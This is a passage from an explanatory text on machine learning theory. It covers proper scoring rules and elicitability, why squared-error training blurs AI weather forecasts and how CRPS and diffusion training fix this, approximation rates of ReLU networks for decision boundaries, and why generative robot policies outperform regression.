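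### Predicting a whole distribution

A yes-or-no label can be written as 1 or 0, and its mean is then the probability of "yes". Squared error on such labels is therefore lowest on average when the prediction is the true probability, as is log loss. In the clinic's case, a network trained well on either loss would output probabilities of illness of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.8 for low, middle and high hormone levels. Doctors who consider a missed case as bad as 25 false alarms should flag a patient whenever $25p>1-p$, that is, when $p$ is above 1/26, or about 0.04. The probabilities for all three bands are above that threshold, which is why examining everyone came out best. If the doctors' priorities changed, they could move the threshold without retraining the network.

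A scoring rule is a loss for predictions that are whole probability distributions. Suppose outcomes really follow the distribution $F$. A scoring rule $S$ is proper if no other forecast $G$ has a lower expected loss than $F$ itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_F[S(F,Y)]\le \mathbb{E}_F[S(G,Y)]$$

A loss is strictly proper if only the true distribution $F$ minimizes its expected value. Log loss is strictly proper. A loss equal to 1 minus the probability assigned to the actual outcome is not proper. For the rain gauge, its expected value is $0.7(1-q)+0.3q=0.7-0.4q$, which is lowest at $q=1$, so a forecaster does best by claiming to be certain of a dry day.

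When the outcome is a number, weather researchers often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), another strictly proper rule. Gneiting and Adrian Raftery showed in 2007 that it can be written as

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}\lvert X-y\rvert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lvert X-X'\rvert$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the forecast's average distance from the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, without which the best forecast would be a single number. A forecast of exactly one value has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error. For the rain gauge, a forecast with the true probabilities has an expected CRPS of 2.1, compared with 3 for a definite "0 mm" and 4.2 for a definite "3 mm".

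### Why no loss targets the variance alone

Designers often want a network to output a measure of its uncertainty, and the variance is a natural choice. But a network with a single output cannot learn the variance by minimising a loss on that output, because no loss has the variance as its only ideal prediction. Statisticians call a feature of a distribution elicitable if such a loss exists for it, as it does for the mean and the quantiles.

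The proof rests on a condition that Gneiting credits to Kent Osband. If a prediction $t$ is ideal for each of two distributions, it is also ideal for any mixture of them, because the expected loss under the mixture is a weighted average of the two separate expected losses, and $t$ minimises both. An outcome that is certain to be 0 and one that is certain to be 1 both have variance 0. A loss for the variance would need 0 as its ideal prediction in both cases, and so also for an even mixture of the two. But that mixture is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, which has variance 0.25. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) states more generally that no loss can have the variance as its ideal prediction if the distributions under consideration include two with the same variance but different means, together with a mixture of them.

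A second output solves the problem. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) shows that the mean and variance are elicitable as a pair, because a loss can target the mean of $Y$ and the mean of $Y^2$, and the variance is the second minus the square of the first. For the rain gauge, the two outputs would be 3 and 30, giving a variance of 30 − 9 = 21. The combined loss can be the sum of two losses, as *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) explains. Expected shortfall, which banks use to measure the average financial loss in the worst cases, is also not elicitable alone, but it is elicitable when paired with the quantile that marks where the worst cases begin.

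### Why squared error blurs a weather map

Weather forecasting shows how the prediction a loss rewards can affect the trained network. GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind released in 2023, takes two recent states of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later, which is about 86 million numbers in the version discussed here. It makes longer forecasts by feeding its outputs back in. Its developers trained it on squared error, and it predicted the general flow of the atmosphere about as well as the best physics-based system, or better. But its maps were too smooth, and the storms it predicted were too weak.

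Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two grid cells, and write 1 for a storm and 0 for none. Forecasting 0.5 in each cell gives a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 wherever the storm hits. Forecasting a full storm in one cell gives an error of 0 if the location is right and 2 if it is wrong, so the expected error is 1. Meteorologists call the error of 2 a double penalty because the misplaced storm counts once where it was forecast and again where it struck. Forecasting no storm also gives an error of 1, so when the location is uncertain, a forecast with a realistic storm scores no better on average than a forecast of calm weather.

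Absolute error doesn't fix this. When the storm is equally likely to be in any of three cells, the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error predicts no storm anywhere, because each cell is more likely to stay calm than to have the storm.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, worked out how much smoothing squared error rewards. They split each map into waves of different lengths. At one wavelength, let $a$ be the size of the variations in the forecast, $b$ their size in the real atmosphere and $\rho$ the correlation between the two. The squared error at that wavelength is then

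$$a^2+b^2-2ab\rho$$

and is lowest at $a=\rho b$. If the forecast can achieve a correlation of only 0.5, the best strategy is to make the variations half their natural size. This lowers the error from 1 to 0.75 when $b$ is 1. Short waves are harder to predict than long ones, so they fade most, and all waves fade further as the forecast reaches further ahead. When Subich and colleagues tracked a coarser version of GraphCast during training, the size of its variations at a wavelength of about 400 km closely followed their correlation with the real weather.

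This fault comes from the loss, so a different network design trained on the same loss should show it too. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, ran ten AI weather models from 30 start dates. All seven models trained on squared error lost energy (the strength of the variations) at short wavelengths, though their designs had little in common. By day 5, more than half the energy was missing at wavelengths of about 500 km, and by day 15, more than half was missing at about 1,300 km. The three models trained on other losses kept their energy. Garg and colleagues also prove that the energy missing from the ideal squared-error forecast at each scale equals the variance that can't be predicted from the starting state.

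They count the effect of the loss as part of estimation error. Here it counts as misspecification, because more data would bring the network closer to the blurred ideal. The ten models also differed in their data and training schedules, so the comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of the loss. An experiment that changes only the loss is better evidence.

### Making one forecast sharp

Subich and colleagues ran such an experiment. They rewrote the squared error at each wavelength as

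$$(a-b)^2+2ab(1-\rho)$$

The first part penalises variations of the wrong size, and the second penalises variations in the wrong place. Shrinking $a$ reduces the second part, which is why fading helps. The new loss replaces $ab$ in the second part with the larger of $a^2$ and $b^2$, so making the forecast's variations smaller than the real ones no longer reduces it. The new loss is then lowest at $a=b$ for any level of correlation, and is still zero only for a perfect forecast. Training the existing GraphCast further on this loss took about 26 GPU-days, while training a model of similar size from scratch takes about a GPU-year.

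The model's effective resolution, the finest scale at which its maps look realistic, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. The improvement is large, but the two figures use different criteria, so their ratio is not exact. At 1,250 km, the original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of their natural energy. The retrained model had no clear cut-off of this kind, so the researchers used 160 km, the scale at which its long forecasts began to contain too much energy.

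Retraining also improved forecasts of cyclone strength, which matter for warnings. Both models predicted the position of Hurricane Ian to within about 125 km five days ahead, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Over the summer of 2022, the retrained model's forecasts of cyclone strength were about as accurate as the reference data it had learned from, and its position forecasts were no worse than the original's.

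To test the models' probability forecasts, the researchers combined nine forecasts of the same moment, started 12 hours apart, and calculated the CRPS. The new loss improved the CRPS for most variables but worsened it for rainfall in the first days. Rain is patchy and never negative, so splitting it into waves makes less sense than for temperature or pressure. The new loss also increased the squared error of the nine-forecast average at short range, where blurring had helped the original model.

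They also retrained GraphCast on plain absolute error for comparison. This version had the best CRPS in 8 of 12 combinations of variable and forecast length, including all those for humidity and wind, and the model trained with the modified loss was best in the other four. But only the model trained with the modified loss kept fine detail in its maps, so a team that compared the versions on CRPS alone might well have chosen a blurry one.

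### Training on many possible forecasts

A single sharp map shows the storm in one place, which is often the wrong one. Forecasting centres therefore run ensembles, which are sets of different forecasts from the same starting point. If 15 of 50 forecasts have a storm over a town, the forecast probability of a storm there is 30%. Developers now train neural networks to produce ensembles in two main ways.

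The first uses the CRPS as the loss. The network takes random numbers as an extra input, so it can produce several forecasts for the same day. The loss is their average distance from the real weather minus half their average distance from each other. Two forecasts per example are enough for training, but Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) explain in *FourCastNet 3* that this can cause a problem with the fair version of the score, which corrects for the small number of forecasts. If one of the two forecasts exactly matches the real weather, the score is zero however absurd the other one is. They began training with the uncorrected version and 16 forecasts per example, and switched to the fair version later.

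The second way is diffusion. Developers add noise to real weather maps and train a network to remove it. To make a forecast, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up over many steps. The loss is usually squared error, but the final map is still sharp. The ideal prediction at each step is the average of all the clean maps that could have produced the noisy one, and the range of possible maps narrows as the network removes noise, until the average is a single sharp map. *GenCast* (2023) describes a Google DeepMind model of this kind that was more accurate than the leading physics-based ensemble on 98.1% of 5,400 measures of average weather over whole regions.

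Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, compared the methods within one framework, ATLAS. They trained one version with CRPS, one with diffusion and one with stochastic interpolants, a method related to diffusion that starts from the current weather instead of pure noise.

| ATLAS version | Time for one six-hour step | Accuracy compared with GenCast |
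|---|---|---|
| Stochastic interpolants | 94 seconds | Better for about seven days, then level |
| Diffusion | 88 seconds | About equal, but worse on the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface |
| CRPS | 3.3 seconds | Worse for two days, better on some variables around days 8 to 10 |

The CRPS version is faster because it runs the main network once per step, and the difference in speed is decisive for anyone who needs hundreds of forecasts. But it also had a larger network and twice as many training cycles as the others, so the table does not show which loss is best for a fixed training budget.

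The CRPS version's forecasts were also too similar, which makes its probabilities overconfident. The ideal prediction under the CRPS has the right spread, so the problem comes from training and not from the loss. Kossaifi and colleagues suggest that the part of the loss that pulls forecasts towards the real weather gives a stronger training signal than the part that pushes them apart.

### Realistic points, unrealistic maps

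The CRPS is strictly proper for one number, but a weather map contains millions. Developers usually calculate the score separately at each location and take the average. To show what this misses, Bonev and colleagues imagine taking a perfect ensemble and randomly shuffling the values among its members, separately at each location. Each location keeps the same set of values, so the average CRPS does not change, but every map now mixes values from unrelated forecasts.

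For the two-cell storm, half the maps in a perfect ensemble have the storm in one cell and half have it in the other. After shuffling, about a quarter of the maps have no storm and another quarter have two. Both ensembles give each cell a 50% chance of a storm and have the same score. If both cells drain into one river, exactly one storm's worth of rain will reach it, as in every map of the perfect ensemble, but about half the shuffled maps have either no rain or double that amount. The CRPS for the total rain is 0 for the perfect ensemble and about 0.125 for the shuffled one, so calculating it would reveal the difference.

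*High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid* (Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem in a Norwegian Meteorological Institute model that forecasts Nordic weather on a 2.5 km grid. It compares three versions of the model. The version trained on squared error blurred separate showers into widespread light rain. The version trained on point-by-point CRPS produced local showers but filled the map with small-scale noise, which was worst below about 10 km. The third version was trained on the point-by-point CRPS plus a CRPS for the strength and position of the waves that make up each map. Each wave depends on every location, so shuffling the locations changes this part of the score. The third version's maps came closest to those of the institute's physics-based model. The point-by-point version skipped the last stage of training, which may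 account for some of its noise.

Over a year of tests at 254 Norwegian weather stations, the third version had a CRPS 13% lower than the physics-based ensemble for temperature and 10% lower for air pressure, but less than 1% lower for wind and rain. Its ensembles still had too little spread. For strong winds, it was no better than the physics-based ensemble and sometimes slightly worse, despite its lower CRPS for wind. Days with light winds dominate the average CRPS because they are the most common. When Storm Dave reached southern Norway in April 2026, both systems gave high probabilities of gales along the exposed coast but low ones at some stations where gales occurred. The institute has run the model four times a day for internal use since October 2025.

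FourCastNet 3 also adds a CRPS for waves, and its accuracy nearly matches GenCast's. It makes a 15-day forecast in about a minute, compared with eight minutes for GenCast on different hardware, and its maps keep a realistic amount of detail for up to 60 days.

But a wave term is not always necessary. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained a Google DeepMind model called FGN on point-by-point CRPS alone. It was eight times faster than GenCast and had a lower CRPS on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and forecast length, by 6.5% on average. It also beat GenCast in 99.9% of cases on averages over whole regions, where it should have done badly if its maps had been patchworks.

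The likely reason is how randomness enters the network. Each FGN forecast step has 87 million output numbers, but forecasts differ from one another only through 32 random numbers, each of which affects the whole globe. The network cannot easily vary one town's weather independently of the next town's, so it can hardly produce a shuffled ensemble, even though one would score just as well. The Norwegian model receives four random numbers at each of 284,000 points. That may be why it needed the extra term, though the two models also differ in resolution and training. The CRPS version of ATLAS uses 3,328 random numbers that act on the whole map, together with a wave term.

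Alet and colleagues say that their design provides intuition but no guarantee. Some FGN maps, particularly of humidity, contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's internal grid, possibly because 32 random numbers are slightly too few. One training run also produced unstable forecasts. The team noticed this only by checking how much energy the maps contained at each wavelength, and they replaced that run with a new one.

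## Estimating approximation error from the shape of the decision surface

The loss determines the ideal prediction, but a network of practical size may not be able to represent it exactly. For a yes-or-no decision, how closely the network can approximate that prediction depends mainly on the shape of the decision surface.

Suppose the clinic takes two measurements instead of one, and a patient is ill exactly when the point given by the two measurements lies inside a certain disc. The designers use a ReLU network, a common type in which each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output consists of flat pieces, so with two inputs its decision surface consists of straight segments. The network needs one unit per side to represent a polygon. Each unit outputs zero on the inner side of its line and a positive number beyond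 it, so the total is zero only inside the polygon.

If the polygon's corners lie on the circle, the network misses the ill patients between its sides and the circle. When ill patients are equally common everywhere in the disc, a regular polygon with $n$ sides misses a share

$$1-\frac{n}{2\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

of them. That is about 10% for 8 sides, 2.5% for 16 and 0.6% for 32. Doubling the number of sides quarters the error, because there are twice as many slivers but each is half as long and a quarter as high.

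A rough boundary is much harder to approximate. For example, the height of a jagged line with smoothness 1/2 can change by as much as $\sqrt{h}$ over a distance $h$, so it can move by 0.1 within a strip 0.01 wide. Halving the error in each strip requires strips a quarter as wide, and therefore four times as many pieces.

### Smoothness and the number of inputs

In *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017) worked out how this trade-off depends on the number of inputs $d$ and the smoothness $\beta$ of the boundary. Near any point, they treat the boundary as a graph that gives one coordinate as a function of the others. With $\beta$ at or below 1, the height of the graph changes by at most a constant times $h^\beta$ over a distance $h$, so $\beta=1$ allows corners but limits the slope. With $\beta=2$, the slope changes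 at a limited rate, and each further whole number limits how fast the next derivative can change.

Let $f$ be 1 on one side of the boundary and 0 on the other, and let $\Phi$ be the network's output. The $L^p$ error is

$$\left(\int |f(x)-\Phi(x)|^p\,dx\right)^{1/p}$$

over a cube of volume 1. For $p=1$ this is the average absolute difference between the output and the right answer when inputs fill the cube evenly. The theorem guarantees that for every error $\varepsilon$ below 1/2 there is a ReLU network that achieves it with at most

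$$c\,\varepsilon^{-p(d-1)/\beta}$$

nonzero weights. The constant $c$ depends on the dimension and the type of boundary but not on $\varepsilon$.

With $p=1$ and 11 inputs, the exponent is $10/\beta$. Halving the error multiplies the size by $2^{10}=1{,}024$ if $\beta=1$, but only by $2^2=4$ if $\beta=5$. The table gives this factor for other cases, including a 28 by 28 pixel image, which has 784 inputs.

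| Smoothness of the boundary | 2 inputs | 11 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 1,048,576 | about $10^{471}$ |
| 1 | 2 | 1,024 | about $10^{236}$ |
| 2 | 1.4 | 32 | about $10^{118}$ |
| 5 | 1.15 | 4 | about $10^{47}$ |

The polygon's error matches the entry for two inputs and smoothness 2, where doubling the size quarters the error. A circle is smoother than that, but the error of a straight-sided approximation does not fall any faster as a result. Curved pieces can use the extra smoothness to reduce the error faster, and a deep ReLU network can approximate such pieces closely.

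The growth along each row is known as the curse of dimensionality. No computer could hold a network that grows by a factor of $10^{47}$ each time its error halves, so networks can solve real image problems only if those problems have much simpler boundaries than the theorem allows for.

### Where the exponent comes from

The proof builds the network in stages. It begins with a single step along one coordinate, which two ReLU units can imitate:

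$$\max\left(0,\tfrac{x}{w}\right)-\max\left(0,\tfrac{x}{w}-1\right)$$

The ramp is 0 for negative $x$, rises to 1 over a width $w$ and then stays at 1. It needs five nonzero weights however narrow it is, though two of them have size $1/w$.

The step then has to follow a curved boundary. Where the boundary gives one coordinate as a function of the other $d-1$, the network approximates that function, subtracts it from the coordinate and feeds the difference into the step. It approximates the function by dividing the space of $d-1$ coordinates into small boxes and using a polynomial in each. Polynomials need multiplication, which ReLU units do not perform directly. The network can build products from squares using $xy=\tfrac12\left((x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\right)$, and squares from sawtooth-shaped functions. Finally, it joins the regions in which different coordinates are given as functions of the others.

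Most of the network's size comes from the number of boxes. In a box of side $h$, the polynomial's error is about $h^\beta$. An error of $\delta$ therefore requires sides of about $\delta^{1/\beta}$, and about $\delta^{-(d-1)/\beta}$ boxes. With 11 inputs and $\beta=1$, halving $\delta$ means halving the sides of the boxes in each of ten directions, which takes 1,024 times as many boxes. With $\beta=5$, the sides shrink by only about 13%, which takes four times as many. The exponent contains $p$ because a completely wrong answer over a volume $\delta$ gives an $L^p$ error of $\delta^{1/p}$.

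The number of layers in Petersen and Voigtlaender's construction depends on the smoothness $\beta$ and the dimension but not on the accuracy, so greater accuracy requires a wider network but not a deeper one. For 11 inputs, they prove that the construction needs at most 33 layers for $\beta=1$ and 71 for $\beta=5$.

They also prove that no other design can do much better for every boundary in the class. A network with $M$ weights, each stored in a limited number of bits, is in effect a file that describes a boundary. If small networks could approximate all boundaries of smoothness $\beta$, they would describe those boundaries in fewer bits than it takes to tell the possible shapes apart. The exponent $p(d-1)/\beta$ is therefore the best possible, apart from a logarithmic factor, for almost any choice of unit, not just ReLU.

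The limit on bits is essential because, without it, a network of fixed size can approximate every continuous function to any accuracy. Petersen and Voigtlaender cite a theorem that proves this for a network with two hidden layers, of $3d$ and $6d+3$ units, and a peculiar smooth, S-shaped activation function. All the information goes into weights too large or too precise for any real computer to store.

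### Error gathers in a thin band

A ReLU network's output is continuous, but the function it has to approximate jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. If two inputs are close enough together on opposite sides of the boundary, the network's outputs are almost equal while the correct outputs differ by 1, so the network is wrong by nearly 0.5 or more on at least one of them. A larger network can narrow the band where this happens but cannot eliminate it. The theorem therefore bounds an average error, not the worst error at any input.

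In a classifier, the designer can get a clean jump by thresholding the output at 1/2, but the jump will still be slightly misplaced, and the network will decide against the Bayes optimum for cases between its boundary and the true one. The added risk also depends on how uncertain those cases are. Under the zero-one loss, a decision against the optimum at an input $x$ adds $|2\eta(x)-1|$ to the risk at $x$, where $\eta(x)$ is the probability of illness. For the clinic's single cut-off, which misses the low-hormone band, this gives $0.1\times|2\times0.6-1|=0.02$, as before.

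Often $\eta$ passes gradually through 1/2, so mistakes close to the boundary increase the expected loss only slightly. They increase it most when the inputs determine the answer. Petersen and Voigtlaender give the example of predicting whether a material will break under a known load. An engineer who wants to apply as much force as is safe will choose loads close to the boundary, where the network is least reliable.

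The theorem's average treats all inputs as equally common, but real cases cluster. If nearly all of the clinic's ill patients had measurements just inside the circle, the octagon would miss far more than 10% of them. In *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary*, Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2022) therefore measure error by the probability that the network misclassifies a case. They assume that a band of width $\varepsilon$ around any graph contains a fraction of the cases no larger than a constant times $\varepsilon^\alpha$, with $\alpha=1$ for evenly spread inputs. They show that without some assumption of this kind, no useful rate holds for all populations.

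Even a thin band can contain most of the cases when there are many inputs. In a three-dimensional ball, the outer 5% of the radius holds 14% of the volume, but in a 50-dimensional ball it holds 92%.

### Boundaries made of simple waves

Some boundaries avoid the curse of dimensionality. In the early 1990s, the statistician Andrew Barron studied functions that are sums of waves,

$$g(x)=c+\int\left(e^{i\langle x,\xi\rangle}-1\right)F(\xi)\,d\xi,\qquad \int|\xi|\,|F(\xi)|\,d\xi<\infty$$

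Here $\xi$ gives the direction and frequency of a wave and $F(\xi)$ its strength. The condition on the right requires the total of strength times frequency to be finite, so high-frequency waves must be weak. Barron proved that a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units can approximate such a function with an error that falls like $N^{-1/2}$, whatever the number of inputs.

The function is a weighted average over a large collection of simple units, and a network can approximate it by sampling $N$ of them at random. The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ regardless of the size of the collection, just as a poll's precision depends on the number of people surveyed and hardly at all on the size of the country.

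Caragea and colleagues applied this to decision surfaces that are locally graphs of Barron functions. With evenly spread inputs, a network with three hidden layers and $N$ units achieves an average error that falls like $N^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes about four times as many units. The jagged line in two dimensions required the same increase, but here it holds for 11 inputs or 784. The number of inputs, $d$, affects the error bound only through a multiplying factor of $d^{3/2}$. They also prove that no method can achieve a faster rate than $N^{-1/2-1/(d-1)}$ for the whole class, which is almost the same rate when $d$ is large. The guarantee for learning from examples is weaker. The error falls roughly like the number of examples to the power $-1/4$, so halving it may take 16 times as much data.

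Barron's condition covers boundaries that combine a moderate number of simple patterns, each varying in one direction. But a general smooth function of $d-1$ variables is guaranteed to meet the condition only if it has more than about $(d-1)/2+1$ derivatives of limited size, which is 6 for 11 inputs and over 390 for a 784-pixel image. The condition does not make hard boundaries easy to approximate, and a designer has no simple way to check whether the boundary in a real problem meets it.

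### Few cases near the boundary

A badly placed boundary does little harm if hardly any cases lie near it. García and Petersen (2025), in *High-dimensional classification problems with Barron regular boundaries under margin conditions*, make this precise with a margin condition, which requires that the share of cases within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the boundary is at most

$$C\varepsilon^{\gamma}$$

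for every $\varepsilon$. The larger the margin exponent $\gamma$, the emptier the neighbourhood of the boundary. If $\gamma=1$, halving the distance halves the limit on the share of cases, but if $\gamma=5$ it divides the limit by 32.

For Barron boundaries and labels without noise, a network with three hidden layers and about $N$ units can provably keep the share of wrong answers below a constant times $N^{-\gamma/2}$. Its boundary can lie within about $N^{-1/2}$ of the true one, so it misclassifies only cases that close to the true boundary, and the margin condition limits their share to about $(N^{-1/2})^\gamma$. For a network that best fits $n$ training examples, the error falls like $n^{-\gamma/(2+\gamma)}$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

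| Margin exponent $\gamma$ | Units needed to halve the error bound | Examples needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 times as many | 2,097,152 times as many |
| 1 | 4 times | 8 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 5 | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |

The full bound also contains a factor of $(d-1)^{\gamma/2}$. A large margin exponent therefore helps only when $N$ is well above the number of inputs times a constant that measures how complicated the boundary is.

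García and Petersen tested the learning rate on problems with 3, 50 and 784 inputs. In the two smaller problems, the boundary was part of a sphere. For the largest, they used images of handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard collection, and added artificial images made by blending real ones. They created margins by randomly deleting examples, with a higher chance of deletion closer to the boundary, for ten values of $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 5. The true boundary for the images is unknown, so they used another trained network's confidence in place of distance to the boundary.

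In all three problems, test error fell faster with more data when the margin was larger. For the images with $\gamma=5$, the test loss fell almost a hundredfold as the training set grew from 249 to 8,624 examples, which is at least as fast as $1/n$. With $\gamma=0.1$, it fell about tenfold.

The result for the small margin is much better than the theory guarantees, since the rate for $\gamma=0.1$ would reduce the error by only about 15% over that range. The experiment supports the claim that margins help, but it also shows how pessimistic the bound can be. Because the researchers created the margins in both the training and test data, the results do not establish how large margins are in real image collections. The test loss also includes estimation and optimisation error, which the experiment did not separate from approximation error.

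### Robots that must switch abruptly

A thin band of error matters more in robot control than in most classification. A robot arm that must change direction as soon as a block touches its target passes through the band on every run, and an action halfway between the two correct ones may push the block out of place.

Behavioural cloning trains a robot's policy, the function that chooses its actions, to copy recorded demonstrations. The usual explicit policy is a network that takes in an observation and outputs an action directly. In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) compared this with an implicit policy, whose network takes in an observation $o$ and a possible action $a$ and outputs a number $E(o,a)$, called the energy. The robot then searches for the action with the lowest energy. During training, the loss is lower when the demonstrated action has lower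 energy than a set of random alternatives.

An implicit policy can jump even though its network is continuous. Take the energy

$$E(o,a)=(a^2-1)^2-oa$$

which has two valleys, one near $a=-1$ and one near $a=1$. When $o$ is slightly negative, the valley near $-1$ is deeper, and when $o$ is slightly positive, the one near $1$ is deeper. As $o$ passes zero, the energy changes smoothly but the best action leaps from one valley to the other. Florence and colleagues prove that a good enough approximation of a suitable energy function always gives an observation and action very close to a correct pair. The robot may switch slightly too early or too late, but it does not choose an action halfway between.

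One experiment isolated the effect of jumps by using a simulated particle that must reach one goal and then immediately head for another. Only one action is right at each moment. With 2,000 demonstrations, implicit policies succeeded at least 95% of the time in spaces of up to 16 dimensions, while explicit policies trained on squared error did so only up to 8 dimensions.

They also ran four tasks on a real robot arm that saw only camera images, with 60 trials per method for each task.

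| Task | Implicit policy | Explicit policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a red block, then a green one, into set places | 85% | 35% |
| Push the two blocks into either place, in either order | 88% | 55% |
| Insert a block into a slot with 1 mm of clearance | 83% | 7% |
| Sort four blue and four yellow blocks | 48% | 20% |

The gap was widest for the insertion task, which needs small nudges that stop at exactly the right moment. This fits the explanation based on jumps, but these tasks are weaker evidence than the particle task. Their demonstrations came from people, and several situations had more than one reasonable action, which causes a different problem for squared error. The explicit policy also did better on two of three simulated kitchen tasks with human demonstrations, and implicit policies generally need more computing time.

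### An abrupt change or several valid actions

At a jump in the decision surface, each observation has one right action, but that action changes suddenly as the observation changes. An explicit network can approximate the jump by becoming steeper, so the remaining error is approximation error. By contrast, a robot facing an obstacle has several valid actions for the same observation. Squared error is minimized by their mean, which would drive the robot into the obstacle, and a larger network would only fit that mean more closely.

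Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this second problem in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), using four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 valid routes. A network trained on squared error averaged the valid routes into an invalid one and never succeeded. It also scored 0% on a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways.

Generative policies avoid the averaging by learning a distribution over actions. Most turn random noise into an action through diffusion, the method GenCast uses for weather maps, or a related method called flow matching. They became popular in robotics in the early 2020s, and many researchers attributed their success to their ability to learn from demonstrations with several valid actions.

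Demonstrations rarely show whether the demonstrator was free to choose between actions or a small difference between observations mattered. A robot almost never sees exactly the same camera image twice, so each observation comes with a single action. If one image leads to a left turn and a very similar one leads to a right turn, a policy that chooses at random and one whose output changes very steeply between the two images can both fit the data.

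Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, tested diffusion policies on an artificial task with 16-dimensional observations and four groups of valid actions for each. Every training set had 1,000 observation-action pairs, arranged as 1,000 observations with one action each, 100 with ten, or 10 with a hundred. When queried at one of its training observations, a policy trained on one action per observation kept producing actions from the group in the data. The policy trained on a hundred actions per observation produced actions evenly from all four groups.

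They recommend collecting several actions from the demonstrator in exactly the same state, which is easy in simulation or when a planning program gives the demonstrations. In a simulated truck-unloading task, policies trained this way produced more varied grasps for the boxes, which helped when another program had to pick the best of several suggestions.

A policy that can produce varied actions can still perform poorly. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes a driving policy that could turn either left or right in similar situations but behaved inconsistently in complex city traffic without a set route. For training only, its developers added a second output that predicted the demonstrated action directly.

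### Why generative policies often do better

If generative policies mostly learn one action per observation, something else must explain their success. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared flow policies with plain regression on 28 standard robot tasks, using the same network designs for both. Flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, all of which needed high precision. Network design mattered much more, and earlier comparisons had often paired generative policies with better designs.

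They then looked for signs that the same observation allowed several valid actions. In situations chosen to be as ambiguous as possible, such as pushing a T-shaped block from its line of symmetry, repeated samples from a flow policy formed a single cluster. Averaging 64 sampled actions, which should ruin a policy that chooses between distinct options, lowered the success rate only from 97% to 95% for the T-shaped block and from 80% to 76% for hanging a tool on a frame. Datres and colleagues similarly estimated close to one group of actions per observation for most of the standard simulated tasks, compared with about two for the surgical robot when they looked at longer sequences of actions.

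In a further test on the tool-hanging task, Pan and colleagues removed the ambiguity by replacing the human demonstrations with ones from a policy that always chose the same action in the same situation. Flow still succeeded more often than regression, by 72% to 64%, but the gap was 8 points, down from 20 with human demonstrations (78% to 58%). Pan and colleagues describe this as a slight narrowing, but hidden ambiguity in the human data could account for a good part of the 20-point gap.

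Flow policies do not seem to be better at jumps either. Pan and colleagues measured how sharply each policy's action changed when the observation changed a little, and the regression policies were steeper in all five comparisons. They also prove that when the valid actions form a single cluster, the refining steps increase the steepness the network can already produce by at most a limited factor.

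The explanation they support combines two features of the training. A flow policy produces its action in several steps, each with its own correct answer during training, and it is trained on inputs containing noise. To test this, they built a policy with only two steps. In the first, the network predicts the action from the observation. In the second, it receives the observation and a blend of 90% correct action and 10% noise, and learns to recover the correct action. When the robot is running, the second step uses the first prediction in place of the correct action, with no noise.

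Both steps use squared error, so the policy does not learn a distribution, but it performed about as well as flow. On the hardest set of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression on squared error. Adding only noise did no better than regression, and adding only the extra step did worse.

All three kinds of policy had the same average error on held-out demonstrations, but the flow and two-step policies chose more plausible actions when small mistakes took the robot into situations that the demonstrations did not cover. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for smooth, deterministic policies, such mistakes can grow exponentially with the length of a run, even in systems that look easy to control. In its experiments, this problem was smaller for diffusion policies than for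 policies trained on squared error, and predicting several actions at once reduced it further. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that generative policies usually come with this practice, called action chunking. A comparison that doesn't account for chunking can therefore make its benefit look like a benefit of the generative method.

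Pan and colleagues did not test energy-based policies, so these findings do not overturn the particle experiment, but they weaken the general argument that a policy succeeds because it can represent more kinds of function. When several actions are valid, a policy has to avoid averaging them, but it need not learn them all. One policy that Datres and colleagues tested learned only one of the two ways to grasp tissue and still succeeded 85% of the time.

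A generative policy that learns several separate actions has the same problem with jumps. It turns random noise into an action through a continuous function, so noise values between those that lead to a left turn and those that lead to a right turn must produce actions in between. Datres and colleagues prove that the steepness of this function limits the number of well-separated actions a policy can represent. On their tasks with 2 and 4 routes, the function was steep and the policy succeeded at least 99% of the time. On the two tasks with 16 routes, the function was flatter. The policy found nearly all the routes, but about half the noise values between them led to invalid routes, and it succeeded less than half the time.

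### How far the theory reaches

The classical universal approximation theorems guarantee that one hidden layer is enough to approximate a continuous function on any bounded region, but they give no upper limit on the number of units it needs.

Approximation rates give more information about network size, but the constant in front is usually unknown. We can learn from a rate that halving the error will take four times as many weights, for example, but not whether the current error is 1% or 10%. The lower bounds also describe the worst boundary in a class. Petersen and Voigtlaender prove that some boundary of smoothness $\beta$ is as hard to approximate as the bound implies, but one that is smoother, or simpler in some other way, may need a far smaller network.

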